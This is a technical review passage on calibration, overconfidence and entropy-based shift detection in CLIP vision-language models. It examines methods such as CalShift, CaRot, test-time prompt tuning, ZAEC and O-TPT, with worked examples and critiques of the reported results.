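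Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models*, attempt to deal with covariate shift and overconfidence together. Their method, CalShift, adds two penalties to CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_1\, I(\theta) + \lambda_2\, \text{CMP}$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty, and θ is the set of parameters being trained. The first penalty, I(θ), is the Fisher information, which is the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, averaged over the data, with its sign reversed. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. When it is large, a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities a lot. Penalising it should lead training to a flatter solution that depends less on which images are in a small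 sample.

Its connection with covariate shift is looser. Khan and colleagues state that the Fisher information equals the KL divergence between the source and target distributions, but their derivation gives only the approximation

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_q - \theta)^\top I(\theta)\,(\theta_q - \theta)$$

where $\theta_q$ are the parameters that best fit the target images. The size of the shift therefore depends on the distance from θ to $\theta_q$ as well as on the curvature. CalShift penalises the curvature alone, and it needs no target images to do so. This may be useful regularisation, but it does not measure how far the images have shifted.

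The second term, the confidence misalignment penalty (CMP), is meant to discourage confident errors. As printed, it divides the probability of the true class by the total probability of the wrong classes that rank above it, so a worse error can get a smaller penalty. If the true class has probability 0.2 and one wrong class has 0.6, the penalty is 0.33. If those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.06.

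A follow-up by Khan, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *StaRFM*, has a version that matches the stated aim:

$$\text{CMP} = \sum_{y' \neq y,\; P(y'|x) > P(y|x)} \frac{P(y'|x)}{1 - P(y'|x)}$$

Here y is the true class, and each wrong class that outranks it adds its odds to the penalty. The two examples now give penalties of 1.5 and 9. But both versions apply only when a wrong class outranks the true one, so the penalty for a training image disappears once the model classifies it correctly. Cross-entropy, however, keeps falling as the gap between the true class and the others widens. The CMP therefore cannot prevent the late growth in confidence that Lv and colleagues observed.

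The reported gains in calibration are small. The reduction in ECE of up to 5.82% is relative. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in several styles, CoOp's ECE fell from 2.92% to 2.75%. On ImageNet-A it fell from 15.34% to 15.00%, compared with 8.34% for zero-shot CLIP. The 3.5% gain in accuracy is in percentage points, from 82.1% to 85.6% on Office-Home and from 82.5% to 86.0% on VLCS, another benchmark with several image sources. On the four ImageNet variants, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points. *StaRFM* reports a much larger improvement in calibration, with an ECE 28% lower than the baselines', and the same 3.5% gain in accuracy.

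The accuracy figures are for CoOp with the Fisher penalty and the ECE figures are for CoOp with the CMP, so these results do not show what a model trained with both would achieve.

Nor does the design separate covariate shift from a shortage of labels. That would require varying the number of labelled images and measuring the benefit on both shifted and unshifted sets at each number. Khan and colleagues varied the number only on ImageNet itself. CoOp's ECE there fell from 3.12% with one image per class to 2.45% with 16, and adding the CMP lowered these to 2.84% and 2.20%. (Their table also credits both penalties with improvements when there are no labelled images at all. A training penalty could have no effect in that case, so it is unclear what this column represents.)

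The limited evidence suggests that CalShift mainly helps with scarce labels. In the comparison across datasets, its gains were largest on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas a method that corrected covariate shift should help most on shifted data. The Fisher penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5.4 points, several times its gain on any of the shifted variants. The CMP lowered the ECE by 9% in relative terms on ImageNet and by 2% to 5% on the variants.

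### Plenty of labels, and a bound on the error

This kind of overconfidence also occurs with many labels. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports results for CLIP fine-tuned on the whole ImageNet training set. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.33% to 81.53%, but on five shifted sets (the four ImageNet variants and ObjectNet) average accuracy fell slightly, from 58.39% to 57.50%, and average ECE rose from 7.36% to 21.86%. On sketches, the model was right 49% of the time, and its average confidence was about 75% if all its calibration error was overconfidence. This training changed both encoders, so the comparison with CoOp is not a clean test of the number of labels. But adding photographs to the training set adds hardly any sketches, and the loss cannot penalise confident errors on images outside the training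 set.

Oh and colleagues looked for something that a user could control with unshifted images alone. For two classes, let h(x) be the predicted probability of the positive class, and let ε(h) be its mean squared distance from an ideal calibrated predictor. Their theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \;\le\; \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{source}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + r_N$$

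The first term on the right is the calibration error on the source images. In the second term, d is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, after scaling each feature to mean zero and variance one. Δ is the lowest combined error that any single predictor could have on both sets of images, and $r_N$ shrinks as the number N of training images grows. The same right-hand side also limits a quantity that combines the classification error on shifted images with the sharpness of the predictions.

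The covariance term, d/$\sigma_{\min}$, grows as features become more correlated, which makes sense because a predictor may then rely on the wrong one. If pointed ears and snow nearly always appear together in the training pictures of foxes, the predictor can't learn which of the two matters, so it may rely on the snow and fail in summer. For two features, d/$\sigma_{\min}$ is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 40 if their correlation is 0.95, because the smallest singular value is then 0.05.

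However, the inequality doesn't usefully limit the error. The singular values of the scaled covariance matrix average one, so the smallest is at most one and the covariance term is at least d, which is 512 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 embeddings. The error on the left can never exceed one. The theorem also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in both sets of images, that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, and that h is a sum of functions of single features. Under these assumptions, a shift can change how features combine but not how common any feature is, whereas blur or a change of style would normally change both.

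The theorem can still suggest a training method. CaRot, the one that Oh and colleagues derived from it, has three parts:

1. It fine-tunes both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss, using captions made from the class names.
2. It pushes the columns of the last image projection matrix towards being perpendicular and of length one, which should increase the smallest singular value.
3. It keeps a "teacher", whose weights are a slow moving average of the model's own, and penalises the model for departing from the teacher's probabilities. Both start as pretrained CLIP.

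CaRot reached an average accuracy of 62.55% on the five shifted sets with an ECE of 7.91%, almost as low as zero-shot CLIP's 7.36%. The improvement in calibration came from combining the contrastive loss with the teacher. Standard fine-tuning had an ECE of 21.86%, which fell to 18.36% with the contrastive loss alone, 16.98% with the teacher alone, and 7.72% with both. Adding the perpendicularity constraint to the contrastive loss lowered the ECE slightly, to 18.03%, but adding it to both raised the ECE slightly, to 7.91%.

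The covariance idea did better in a toy experiment with 1,000 artificial Gaussian features, where encouraging the smallest singular value to be larger lowered the ECE on shifted data from 24.8% to 17.8%. However, the experiment shifted the means of some features, which violates the theorem's assumption about them, so the result supports the method more than the proof.

### Staying close to pretrained CLIP

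If overconfidence comes from moving too far from pretrained CLIP, the distance moved might indicate how much to correct. Shift-Aware Calibration (SAC), by Lv and colleagues, measures it for each test image as z, the average absolute change in similarity across the classes between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. It then multiplies the fine-tuned logits by

$$\gamma = 1.10\,e^{-15z}$$

An average change of about 0.006 leaves the logits unchanged. A change of 0.02 multiplies them by a factor γ of 0.81, and a change of 0.05 by 0.52. This scaling keeps the predicted class the same and requires no labeled target images. An optional step squares γ when it is below 0.9 or above 1.

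In domain-generalization tests, where the style of the images changes, SAC lowered the average ECE of five prompt-learning methods from 4.22% to 3.27%. All five improved, but by different amounts. The ECE of KgCoOp, which keeps its learned prompts close to hand-written ones, fell from 4.49% to 2.96%, while that of PromptSRC fell only from 4.10% to 3.89%. On new classes, the basic rule lowered the average ECE from 5.31% to 4.88%, and the optional squaring lowered it further to 4.19%, which was more than half of the total reduction.

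Unlike the logit range, SAC's measure counts changes that are the same for every similarity, even though they do not affect the posterior. If fine-tuning lowers every similarity by 0.02, z is 0.02 and SAC softens the prediction unnecessarily. Murugesan and colleagues found that logit norms fall, which suggests that such changes occur. Subtracting the average change before computing z would remove them.

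*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* instead constrains the class embeddings during training. One penalty keeps their mean and covariance close to those of the original embeddings, so individual classes can move without the whole set spreading out or collapsing. A second penalty, meant to counter underconfidence on the trained classes, encourages a margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class that is large on average and varies little.

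With CoOp, the two together lowered the ECE from 6.35% to 2.93% on trained classes and from 12.45% to 4.79% on new ones, avoiding the trade-off that the range remedies had. Preserving the geometry seems to be what helps on new classes. For MaPLe on ten datasets, the published ECEs for new classes average 6.15% without either penalty, 6.15% with the lead penalty alone and 4.48% with both. (The paper's own average for the lead penalty alone is 5.09%, which does not match its figures for the individual datasets.)

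The results under covariate shift are harder to compare, because the methods started from differently trained models:

| Method | Test sets | ECE before | ECE after | Zero-shot ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling to the zero-shot range, on CoOp | Four ImageNet variants | 6.61% | 4.90% | 4.78% |
| CalShift's CMP, on CoOp | Four ImageNet variants | 7.76% | 7.55% | 4.79% |
| SAC, on five prompt-learning methods | Domain-generalization tests | 4.22% | 3.27% | not given |
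| CaRot, against standard fine-tuning | Four ImageNet variants and ObjectNet | 21.86% | 7.91% | 7.36% |

CalShift's penalty, which acts only on misclassified training images, removed 7% of the calibration error that CoOp had added. Rescaling, in a separate test, removed over 90% of the error CoOp had added there, and CaRot avoided a similar share of the calibration error that standard fine-tuning added. Rescaling and CaRot also act on correctly classified images, and both use a reference that starts from pretrained CLIP. Rescaling needs a second set of logits for every test image, whereas CaRot needs its teacher only during training.

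## How adapting at test time by lowering entropy breaks the entropy signal

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the images it is classifying. Because it has no labels, it usually relies on the model's own confidence to guide the adjustment. This often makes CLIP more accurate on shifted images, but it also lowers the entropy of the posterior for reasons that have little to do with the image, which makes entropy a less reliable sign of shift.

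### Test-time prompt tuning

The best-known method is test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*. Like CoOp, it replaces the words "a photo of a" with four trainable vectors, but it tunes them afresh for every test image:

1. It makes 63 random crops of the image and adds the original, giving 64 views.
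2. It classifies every view and keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy, which is six views.
3. It averages the six posteriors.
4. It takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of that average.
5. It classifies the original image with the new prompt, then resets the prompt for the next image.

The second step is there because a random crop may miss the object, which often gives a flat posterior. With a ResNet-50 encoder, TPT raised average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants from 40.69% to 43.89%, and about half of that gain disappeared when it used all 64 views. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 60.8% on average, and from 47.9% to 54.8% on ImageNet-A.

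TPT barely improved CLIP's accuracy on artificially corrupted images. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 adaptation methods in one code base and found that TPT scored 25.55% on ImageNet-C, against 25.51% for zero-shot CLIP. A likely reason is that every crop of a noisy photograph is also noisy.

### What the objective rewards

Ordinary training lowers −ln p for the correct class. TPT has no label, so it lowers the entropy of the averaged posterior $\bar p$ instead. Suppose $\bar p$ is 0.5 for fox, 0.4 for badger and 0.1 for deer, with an entropy H of 0.94. If all the views had this posterior and the step could move the logits directly, it would change each logit in proportion to $p_k(\log p_k + H)$. This is +0.125 for fox, +0.011 for badger and −0.136 for deer, so fox's lead over the other classes grows. The step would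 be the same if the photograph showed a badger, because the formula doesn't depend on the true class.

The real step changes a prompt that all the classes share, so the logits follow these pushes only loosely. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) reports one measurement in which a logit changed in the predicted direction 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The step is also about the same size for every image, even one that gives little reason to change the prompt, because TPT resets its optimiser, AdamW, for each image, and AdamW's first step depends on the signs of the gradient's components but hardly at all on their size.

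Shu and colleagues intended the objective to make the views agree with one another. It can do so, but it doesn't have to, because the entropy of an average has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \text{average entropy of the views} + \text{disagreement between them}$$

Suppose a model assigns fox 0.9 and badger 0.1 on one view of an image, and the reverse on another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. The remaining 0.37 comes from disagreement between the two predictions. An adaptation step can lower the entropy of the average by making the model more confident in the class it already favors on each view. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a case in which the loss fell slightly while the disagreement rose.

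Results on real images largely match the formula. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared posteriors before and after entropy minimisation. Entropy fell by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for wrong ones. On DTD, a texture dataset, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 0.61 afterwards. For 20.9% of images, the class that the augmented views favoured differed from the prediction for the original image, so TPT can sharpen its posterior towards one class and then predict another.

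Some later methods optimize for confidence even more directly. TTL, from Imam, Gani and colleagues (2024) in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trains small matrices inside the image encoder to lower a weighted entropy over all 64 views. They introduced the weights because they observed that low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, but the objective still rewards confidence in whichever class has the highest probability. When Liang and colleagues tested TTL on the ImageNet variants, its accuracy was 62.46% and its ECE was 34.30%.

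Minimising entropy is still a reasonable way to improve accuracy, although it makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. Huang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including training on the model's own predicted labels, and found it the strongest and most stable. On most images, confident views are right more often than unconfident ones, so moving the prediction towards them usually helps or does no harm.

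### Sharper posteriors for the same predictions

If adaptation makes a model more accurate, some added confidence is justified. To remove this complication, Jiang and colleagues looked in August 2026 only at images whose predicted class stayed the same. Accuracy on those images can't change, so any added confidence has to come from sharpening alone. They used ImageNet-A, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, and four methods:

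| Method | Images with the same prediction | Change in confidence | Change in entropy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.85% | +12.90 points | −0.498 | +10.50 points |
| TPS | 65.89% | +29.74 points | −1.279 | +20.34 points |
| TDA | 89.93% | +8.78 points | −0.347 | +8.59 points |
| DPE | 61.21% | +29.48 points | −1.209 | +19.18 points |

TPS learns a shift for each class embedding, and DPE updates a text embedding and an image embedding for each class as the test images arrive. TDA takes no gradient steps, but stores earlier test images and adds similarity scores from them to CLIP's logits. This can widen the gaps between classes as a gradient step can, so predictions can sharpen even without an entropy loss.

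For TPS and DPE, ECE rose by about 10 points less than confidence did. The images whose predicted class stays the same despite such a large change are probably the easier ones, and zero-shot CLIP may have been underconfident on them. If so, some of the added confidence corrected that underconfidence before the rest made the model overconfident.

Across datasets and methods, a larger fall in entropy went with a larger rise in ECE. Within ImageNet-A, among images whose entropy fell, those with the largest falls also had the largest growth in confidence relative to accuracy. Images whose entropy rose or stayed the same showed no consistent pattern.

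Adaptation lowers entropy by a large amount compared with the rise that an alarm for shift would look for. Adachi and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's average entropy was 0.47 higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. TPT lowers entropy by about that much even when the predicted class stays the same. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Adaptation also seems to sharpen predictions on ordinary photographs (TPT raised the ECE on ImageNet from 1.96% to 9.64%), so shifted images may still have higher entropy than ordinary ones afterward. But a threshold set on zero-shot posteriors will miss many shifted images if it is applied to adapted posteriors.

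### Returning to the zero-shot level of uncertainty

Zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated on many of these datasets, so its uncertainty can serve as a reference that needs no labels. Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration (ZAEC), the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps the adapted prediction but restores the zero-shot entropy:

1. It computes the entropy of the zero-shot posterior and of the adapted posterior for the same image.
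2. If the adapted entropy is at least as high, it changes nothing.
3. If it is lower, ZAEC divides the adapted logits by the temperature that brings the entropy back up to the zero-shot value.

Only one temperature restores the original entropy, because entropy rises steadily with temperature. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives dog 0.5, cat 0.3 and horse 0.2, and adaptation changes this to cat 0.8, dog 0.15 and horse 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.61. A temperature of about 3.1 restores it, giving cat 0.50, dog 0.29 and horse 0.20. The prediction is still "cat", but with about the same confidence that CLIP originally had in "dog".

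The averages for the four ImageNet variants show how much this helps. The fitted temperature in the fourth column comes from labelled source images:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with fitted temperature | ECE with ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.19% | 4.97% | not given | not applicable |
| TPT | 59.80% | 12.09% | 6.74% | 5.64% |
| TPS | 63.23% | 28.47% | 14.14% | 8.19% |
| TDA | 58.51% | 10.93% | 7.05% | 5.59% |
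| DPE | 63.87% | 22.37% | 10.80% | 6.68% |

Rescaling each image's logits to their zero-shot range, which worked well for CoOp, left an ECE of 9% to 25% for these methods.

Confidence-based Temperature Scaling (CoTS), from Liang and colleagues, matches confidence instead of entropy. They first ran a crude test that kept TPT's predicted class but reported zero-shot CLIP's confidence. This alone removed much of the calibration error, which suggests that inflated confidence causes most of it. But the predicted class and the confidence then come from different posteriors, so the confidence may belong to a different class.

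CoTS avoids this by fitting a temperature for each image. It takes the six augmented views with the lowest entropy after adaptation, excluding the original image. It then finds the temperature that minimizes the average squared difference between TPT's confidence and zero-shot CLIP's on those views, and applies that temperature to the original image. This lowered TPT's ECE on the ImageNet variants from 11.90% to 5.30% without changing accuracy.

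A variant called E-CoTS also uses the augmented views in the prediction. It applies the fitted temperature to the posteriors for the original image and the six views, then combines the original's posterior with the average of the other six. The original's weight is the average cosine similarity between the class embeddings, so the original counts for more when the classes are hard to tell apart. E-CoTS had an ECE of 5.38% and raised accuracy from TPT's 60.74% to 62.95%. Most of the calibration gain therefore comes from the temperature, and the extra accuracy comes from combining the views.

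Both methods inherit the calibration errors of the zero-shot model they use as a reference. On Caltech101, where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident, DPE's sharpening lowered the ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%, but ZAEC reversed this useful sharpening and raised the ECE to 5.38%. ZAEC also raised TDA's ECE on ImageNet-R from 1.50% to 4.48%. On ImageNet-A, where the zero-shot model is overconfident with an ECE of 8.3%, TPT had an ECE of 8.19% with ZAEC and 7.85% with CoTS. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP would be a poor reference on ImageNet-A, where its zero-shot ECE is 21%.

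ZAEC adds little for detecting shift. Its output has the higher of the zero-shot entropy and the adapted entropy, but a user who needs entropy only to detect shift can compute it from the zero-shot posterior before adaptation.

Choi and colleagues replace TPT's objective instead of correcting its output. Their loss is the KL divergence from the averaged posterior of the augmented views to the posterior of the original image. The original's confidence should rise if the views' predictions agree on a class and fall if they are uncertain or conflict. Before averaging, they scale each view by its own temperature, which falls linearly from 10 to 0.1 as the view's confidence rises from 0 to 1. Views with confidence below about 0.91 get a temperature above 1, which flattens their posteriors.

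With this loss, entropy fell by about 0.25 for correct predictions and rose by about 0.14 for wrong ones. The average ECE on the ImageNet variants was 3.55%, compared with 11.99% for TPT and 5.04% for zero-shot CLIP in the same tests, and accuracy was within half a point of TPT's. Because the loss doesn't use zero-shot CLIP as its target, zero-shot CLIP's calibration doesn't limit how well calibrated the adapted model can be. The method relies on the augmented views instead, and Choi and colleagues have not tested how much the results depend on the two extreme temperatures.

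### Spreading the class embeddings apart

An older group of remedies keeps TPT's entropy loss and adds a penalty on the class embeddings. C-TPT, from 2024, rewards a prompt for moving the embeddings away from their common centre. Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, objected that embeddings can all be far from the centre while some of them remain close to each other. Their method penalises similarity between pairs:

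$$L_{\text{O-TPT}} = L_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\,\|EE^\top - I\|^2$$

Each row of E is a class embedding, so $EE^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of classes. The penalty would be zero if all the classes were at right angles to one another. (That is impossible for ImageNet, because a 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 such directions and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.)

Sharifdeen and colleagues found that prompts with less similar class embeddings tended to have a lower ECE. They also split a set of flower photographs in half by how similar the class embeddings were after TPT. TPT's ECE was 15.97% in the half with more similar embeddings and 9.45% in the other, and O-TPT lowered these to 4.75% and 3.80%. But TPT was also less accurate in the half with more similar embeddings (62.80% versus 79.09%), so similar embeddings may partly be a sign of harder images.

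It is odd that spreading the embeddings would lower confidence, because in CoOp, larger differences between class embeddings can widen the gaps between logits and make the model more confident. A simpler explanation is that the penalty leaves the entropy loss little influence. The method takes only one step of nearly fixed size, so the step's direction depends on the relative influence of the two terms. With 1,000 classes, the penalty sums about a million squared similarities and, as printed, multiplies the total by 18, while the entropy can't exceed 6.9. The penalty also doesn't depend on the image, so it would push the prompt in much the same direction every time.

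The results fit this explanation. When Liang and colleagues ran O-TPT on the ImageNet variants, its accuracy was 57.51% and its ECE 4.97%, almost identical to zero-shot CLIP's 57.22% and 4.98%. C-TPT fell between zero-shot CLIP and TPT on both measures, at 59.25% and 6.67%. Much of the improvement in calibration may come from undoing the adaptation. Choi and colleagues also found that their loss, which has no penalty for similarity, spread the texture classes slightly further apart than O-TPT did. Spread-out embeddings could be a by-product of adaptation that avoids needless sharpening. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of spreading the embeddings from that of undoing the adaptation by measuring how far O-TPT's entropy term moves the prompt.

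### Does low entropy pick out the right views?

TPT also uses entropy to select which views to use. In November 2026, Sukumar and Thayasiyam published an audit of this choice. They computed the embeddings of 64 views per image once and reused them in every comparison, so only one stage of the method varied at a time. On ImageNet-A, selecting the low-entropy views raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points. The way of combining them added 2.13 points, and the gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points.

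The last figure applies to a pipeline that predicts from the average posterior of the selected views. The published TPT predicts from the original image, so the other views can affect its prediction only through the gradient step. The audit supports dropping the step and using the average directly, but it doesn't show that the step has no effect in TPT.

A better choice of views can only help if the averaged prediction is wrong and at least one view is right. Between 49% and 73% of errors were of this kind, and the audit calls them reducible. For each image, Sukumar and Thayasiyam then computed an AUROC for how well low entropy ranked correct views above incorrect ones. These are the averages over six datasets for each encoder:

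| Images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Reducible errors | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Reducible errors, split-half control | 0.503 | 0.501 |

On the errors that better selection could fix, entropy ranked the views no better than chance.

The split-half control tests for selection bias. An image counts as a reducible error only if its averaged prediction is wrong, and confident views tend to agree. Selecting these images might therefore favour cases where the confident views happened to be wrong together, which would lower the AUROC even if confidence were normally a good guide. The audit randomly split each image's 64 views into two halves, using the first to decide whether the image was a reducible error and only the second to compute the AUROC. The results with and without the control differed by at most 0.003 in all twelve runs.

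This rules out bad luck with particular crops, but both halves still come from the same image. If a snowy background makes the confident crops wrong in one half, it will probably do so in the other. The 0.503 comes from images where selection by entropy has already failed, and almost any score would look worse on its own failures. The result still shows a limit that matters to users, because those are the images where better selection could add accuracy.

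In the same design, selecting views from the second half by entropy gave the right answer on 20.15% of these images, and selecting them at random gave it on 17.17%. Neither figure is zero because an image misclassified with the first half of the views can be classified correctly with the second. An oracle that used the correct label to choose the same number of views reached 84.03%. Entropy's advantage over random selection was 2.98 points (95% interval 1.28 to 4.72), about 4.5% of the oracle's gain over random selection. So entropy still carries a little information here, although ranking all the views by entropy does no better than chance.

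Part of the reason is that entropy doesn't depend on which class gets which probability. A view with fox at 0.9 and badger at 0.1 has the same entropy as one with fox at 0.1 and badger at 0.9. The same is true of the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and any other score that stays the same when the class names are shuffled.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how much it helps to know which class each probability belongs to. They trained two predictors of how much probability a view gives to the true class. One received the view's probabilities sorted by size, and the other received them in class order. Selecting views with the class-order predictor was 8.60 percentage points more accurate on average, and it was better in all 40 combinations of eight datasets and five encoders. Even so, it recovered only 21.7% of the oracle's gain, compared with 8.4% for the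 sorted predictor, and both were trained with correct labels. Most of the gap to the oracle therefore has some cause other than missing class information.

Cropping is one likely cause. Farina and colleagues (2024), whose work Sukumar and Thayasiyam build on, found that augmentation makes CLIP overconfident, not just noisier. The crops in the audit cover 8% to 100% of the image. A small crop of a fox photograph might contain only snow, which could strongly match "ski" or "snowmobile" and no other label. The prediction for that crop would have low entropy, so the method could keep it and discard a wider crop that shows the fox.

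Farina and colleagues' method, ZERO, keeps the low-entropy views but sets their temperature to zero, so that each view casts one vote for its top class. Inflated confidence can still get a view selected, but it no longer gives that view extra weight. ZERO needs no gradient step. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it was 60.93% accurate on the ImageNet variants, compared with 59.91% for TPT. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was only 22.95%, below zero-shot CLIP's 25.51%, so confident predictions on crops of corrupted images may be especially unreliable.

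Ranking views by a mixture of entropy and crop area, which is already available to the software, raised average accuracy on 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2% and improved 14 of them. The mixture had two settings tuned on other images from the same dataset, while the entropy baseline had none, so tuning may account for some of the gain. On reducible errors, crop area alone ranked views barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.510. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested two explanations of why adding crop area helps and rejected both.

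### When sharpening raises the error rate

Lowering entropy can also make predictions worse. *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with majorization, a way of comparing how concentrated two distributions are. One posterior majorizes another if its largest probability is at least as large as the other's, its two largest add up to at least as much, and so on. The majorizing posterior then has equal or lower entropy.

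In the ZAEC example, the adapted posterior of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 majorizes the zero-shot posterior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Majorization compares sorted probabilities, so this holds even though the top class changed from dog to cat.

Chen and colleagues prove that an adapted posterior has lower entropy and keeps the class that the model would choose without any shift, provided that three conditions hold:

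- The adapted posterior majorizes the one before adaptation.
- The unshifted model's top class still ranks above its runner-up.
- No probability differs from its unshifted value by as much as half the unshifted lead of the top class.

The third condition alone is enough to preserve the predicted class. If the unshifted model gives fox 0.6 and badger 0.3, the lead is 0.3, and two probabilities that each move by less than 0.15 can't switch order. Majorization only ensures that the entropy is lower. Nobody can check the third condition during use, because the unshifted posterior is unknown. Even if the condition holds, the preserved class might be wrong, because the unshifted model might have been wrong.

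The model in their experiments combines class logits from an image branch and a text branch, with an adjustable weight. Suppose the image branch's logit for fox is 2 higher than its logit for badger, and the text branch's logit for badger is 3 higher than its logit for fox. With equal weights, badger leads by 0.5. Shifting weight to the text branch increases that lead and lowers the entropy, so entropy minimisation will tend to shift weight that way even if the text branch ranks badger higher because of garbled prompts.

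When the researchers altered the prompts without changing the classes or images, adapting the weight by entropy alone reduced accuracy from 57.97% to 55.40%. Under the most severe alterations, it fell from 25.48% to 22.11%. In a separate test with altered prompts, 56.03% of the adapted predictions were wrong, and 46.50% were both wrong and more confident than before, which is more than four in five of the errors. A version that also estimated which branch had drifted further, and limited that branch's weight, reduced the share of wrong predictions to 34.53% and the share that were both wrong and more confident to 28.21%.

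However, changes to the prompts are not covariate shift. When only the images were corrupted, entropy minimisation raised accuracy slightly, from 25.45% to 26.39% on ImageNet-C and from 35.80% to 37.96% on CIFAR-100-C. When both the images and the prompts were changed, accuracy stayed at 21.68%. The clearest evidence that sharpening causes new errors therefore comes from damaged prompts. On shifted images, adaptation more consistently harms the confidence of predictions whose class it leaves unchanged.

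## Entropy, divergence from uniform and related scores for a single image

To use a posterior as an alarm, a program has to reduce it to one number, such as entropy, and compare that number with a threshold. Several other scores use the same K similarities but weight them differently, so they can rank the same images differently. Researchers designed most of these scores to detect images of unlisted classes, and the results in this section are for that task.

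### Two divergences from the uniform distribution

Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of log ratios between two distributions, and its value depends on which of the two supplies the weights. Weighting by the posterior p gives

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \sum_k p_k\log p_k + \log K\sum_k p_k = \log K - H(p)$$

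The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. For a fixed class list, log K is the same for every image, so a lower entropy always means a higher divergence. The two scores therefore rank images identically and have the same AUROC.

Weighting by u instead gives every class an equal say:

$$\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\log p_k$$

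In a softmax, $\log p_k = z_k - \text{logsumexp}(z)$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class k and logsumexp(z) is the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \text{logsumexp}(z) - \text{mean}(z) - \log K$$

The mean logit gives every class equal weight, however improbable the class is. If the logit of a very improbable class falls by 1, the mean falls by 1/K while logsumexp barely changes, so KL(u‖p) rises by about 1/K. KL(p‖u) barely changes, because the class already had almost no probability. KL(p‖u) cannot exceed log K, whereas KL(u‖p) has no upper limit.

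The two divergences can therefore disagree. Suppose a wildlife camera takes two pictures, and a classifier gives these probabilities for fox, badger and deer:

| Posterior | Entropy | KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The picture with a clear favourite is further from uniform by entropy and KL(p‖u), but the picture that could equally well be a fox or a badger is further by KL(u‖p), because the classifier gives deer almost no probability there. If the probability of deer fell to 0.0001 and the other two stayed almost equal, KL(u‖p) would rise to 2.43, even though it would be no clearer whether the picture shows a fox or a badger. Entropy would fall only to 0.69.

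### What a nearly flat posterior still contains

At τ = 1, CLIP's posteriors are almost uniform, because the similarities fall within a narrow band. They can still differ from one another in a systematic way. Let $\bar s$ be the average of the K cosine similarities, and write each probability as $p_k = (1+\varepsilon_k)/K$. When τ is much larger than the differences between the similarities, expanding the softmax gives $\varepsilon_k \approx (s_k - \bar s)/\tau$. The $\varepsilon_k$ sum to zero, so

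$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(1+\varepsilon_k)\log(1+\varepsilon_k) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left(\varepsilon_k + \frac{\varepsilon_k^2}{2}\right) = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{2\tau^2}$$

Here Var(s) is the variance of the K similarities. The same expansion gives KL(u‖p) the same limit, so the two divergences agree at high temperatures even if they disagree at τ = 0.01.

The dog photograph from the first worked example had similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 to dog, cat and horse, and the bicycle had 0.19, 0.16 and 0.17. At τ = 1, their top probabilities are 0.340 and 0.339, barely above one third. The variance of the similarities is 0.00027 for the dog and 0.00016 for the bicycle, so KL(p‖u) is 0.00013 and 0.00008, and the dog photograph is still further from uniform. Doubling τ would divide both divergences by about four and leave their order unchanged. Near-uniform posteriors can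 therefore still be used to rank images by divergence, although their probabilities are useless as measures of confidence.

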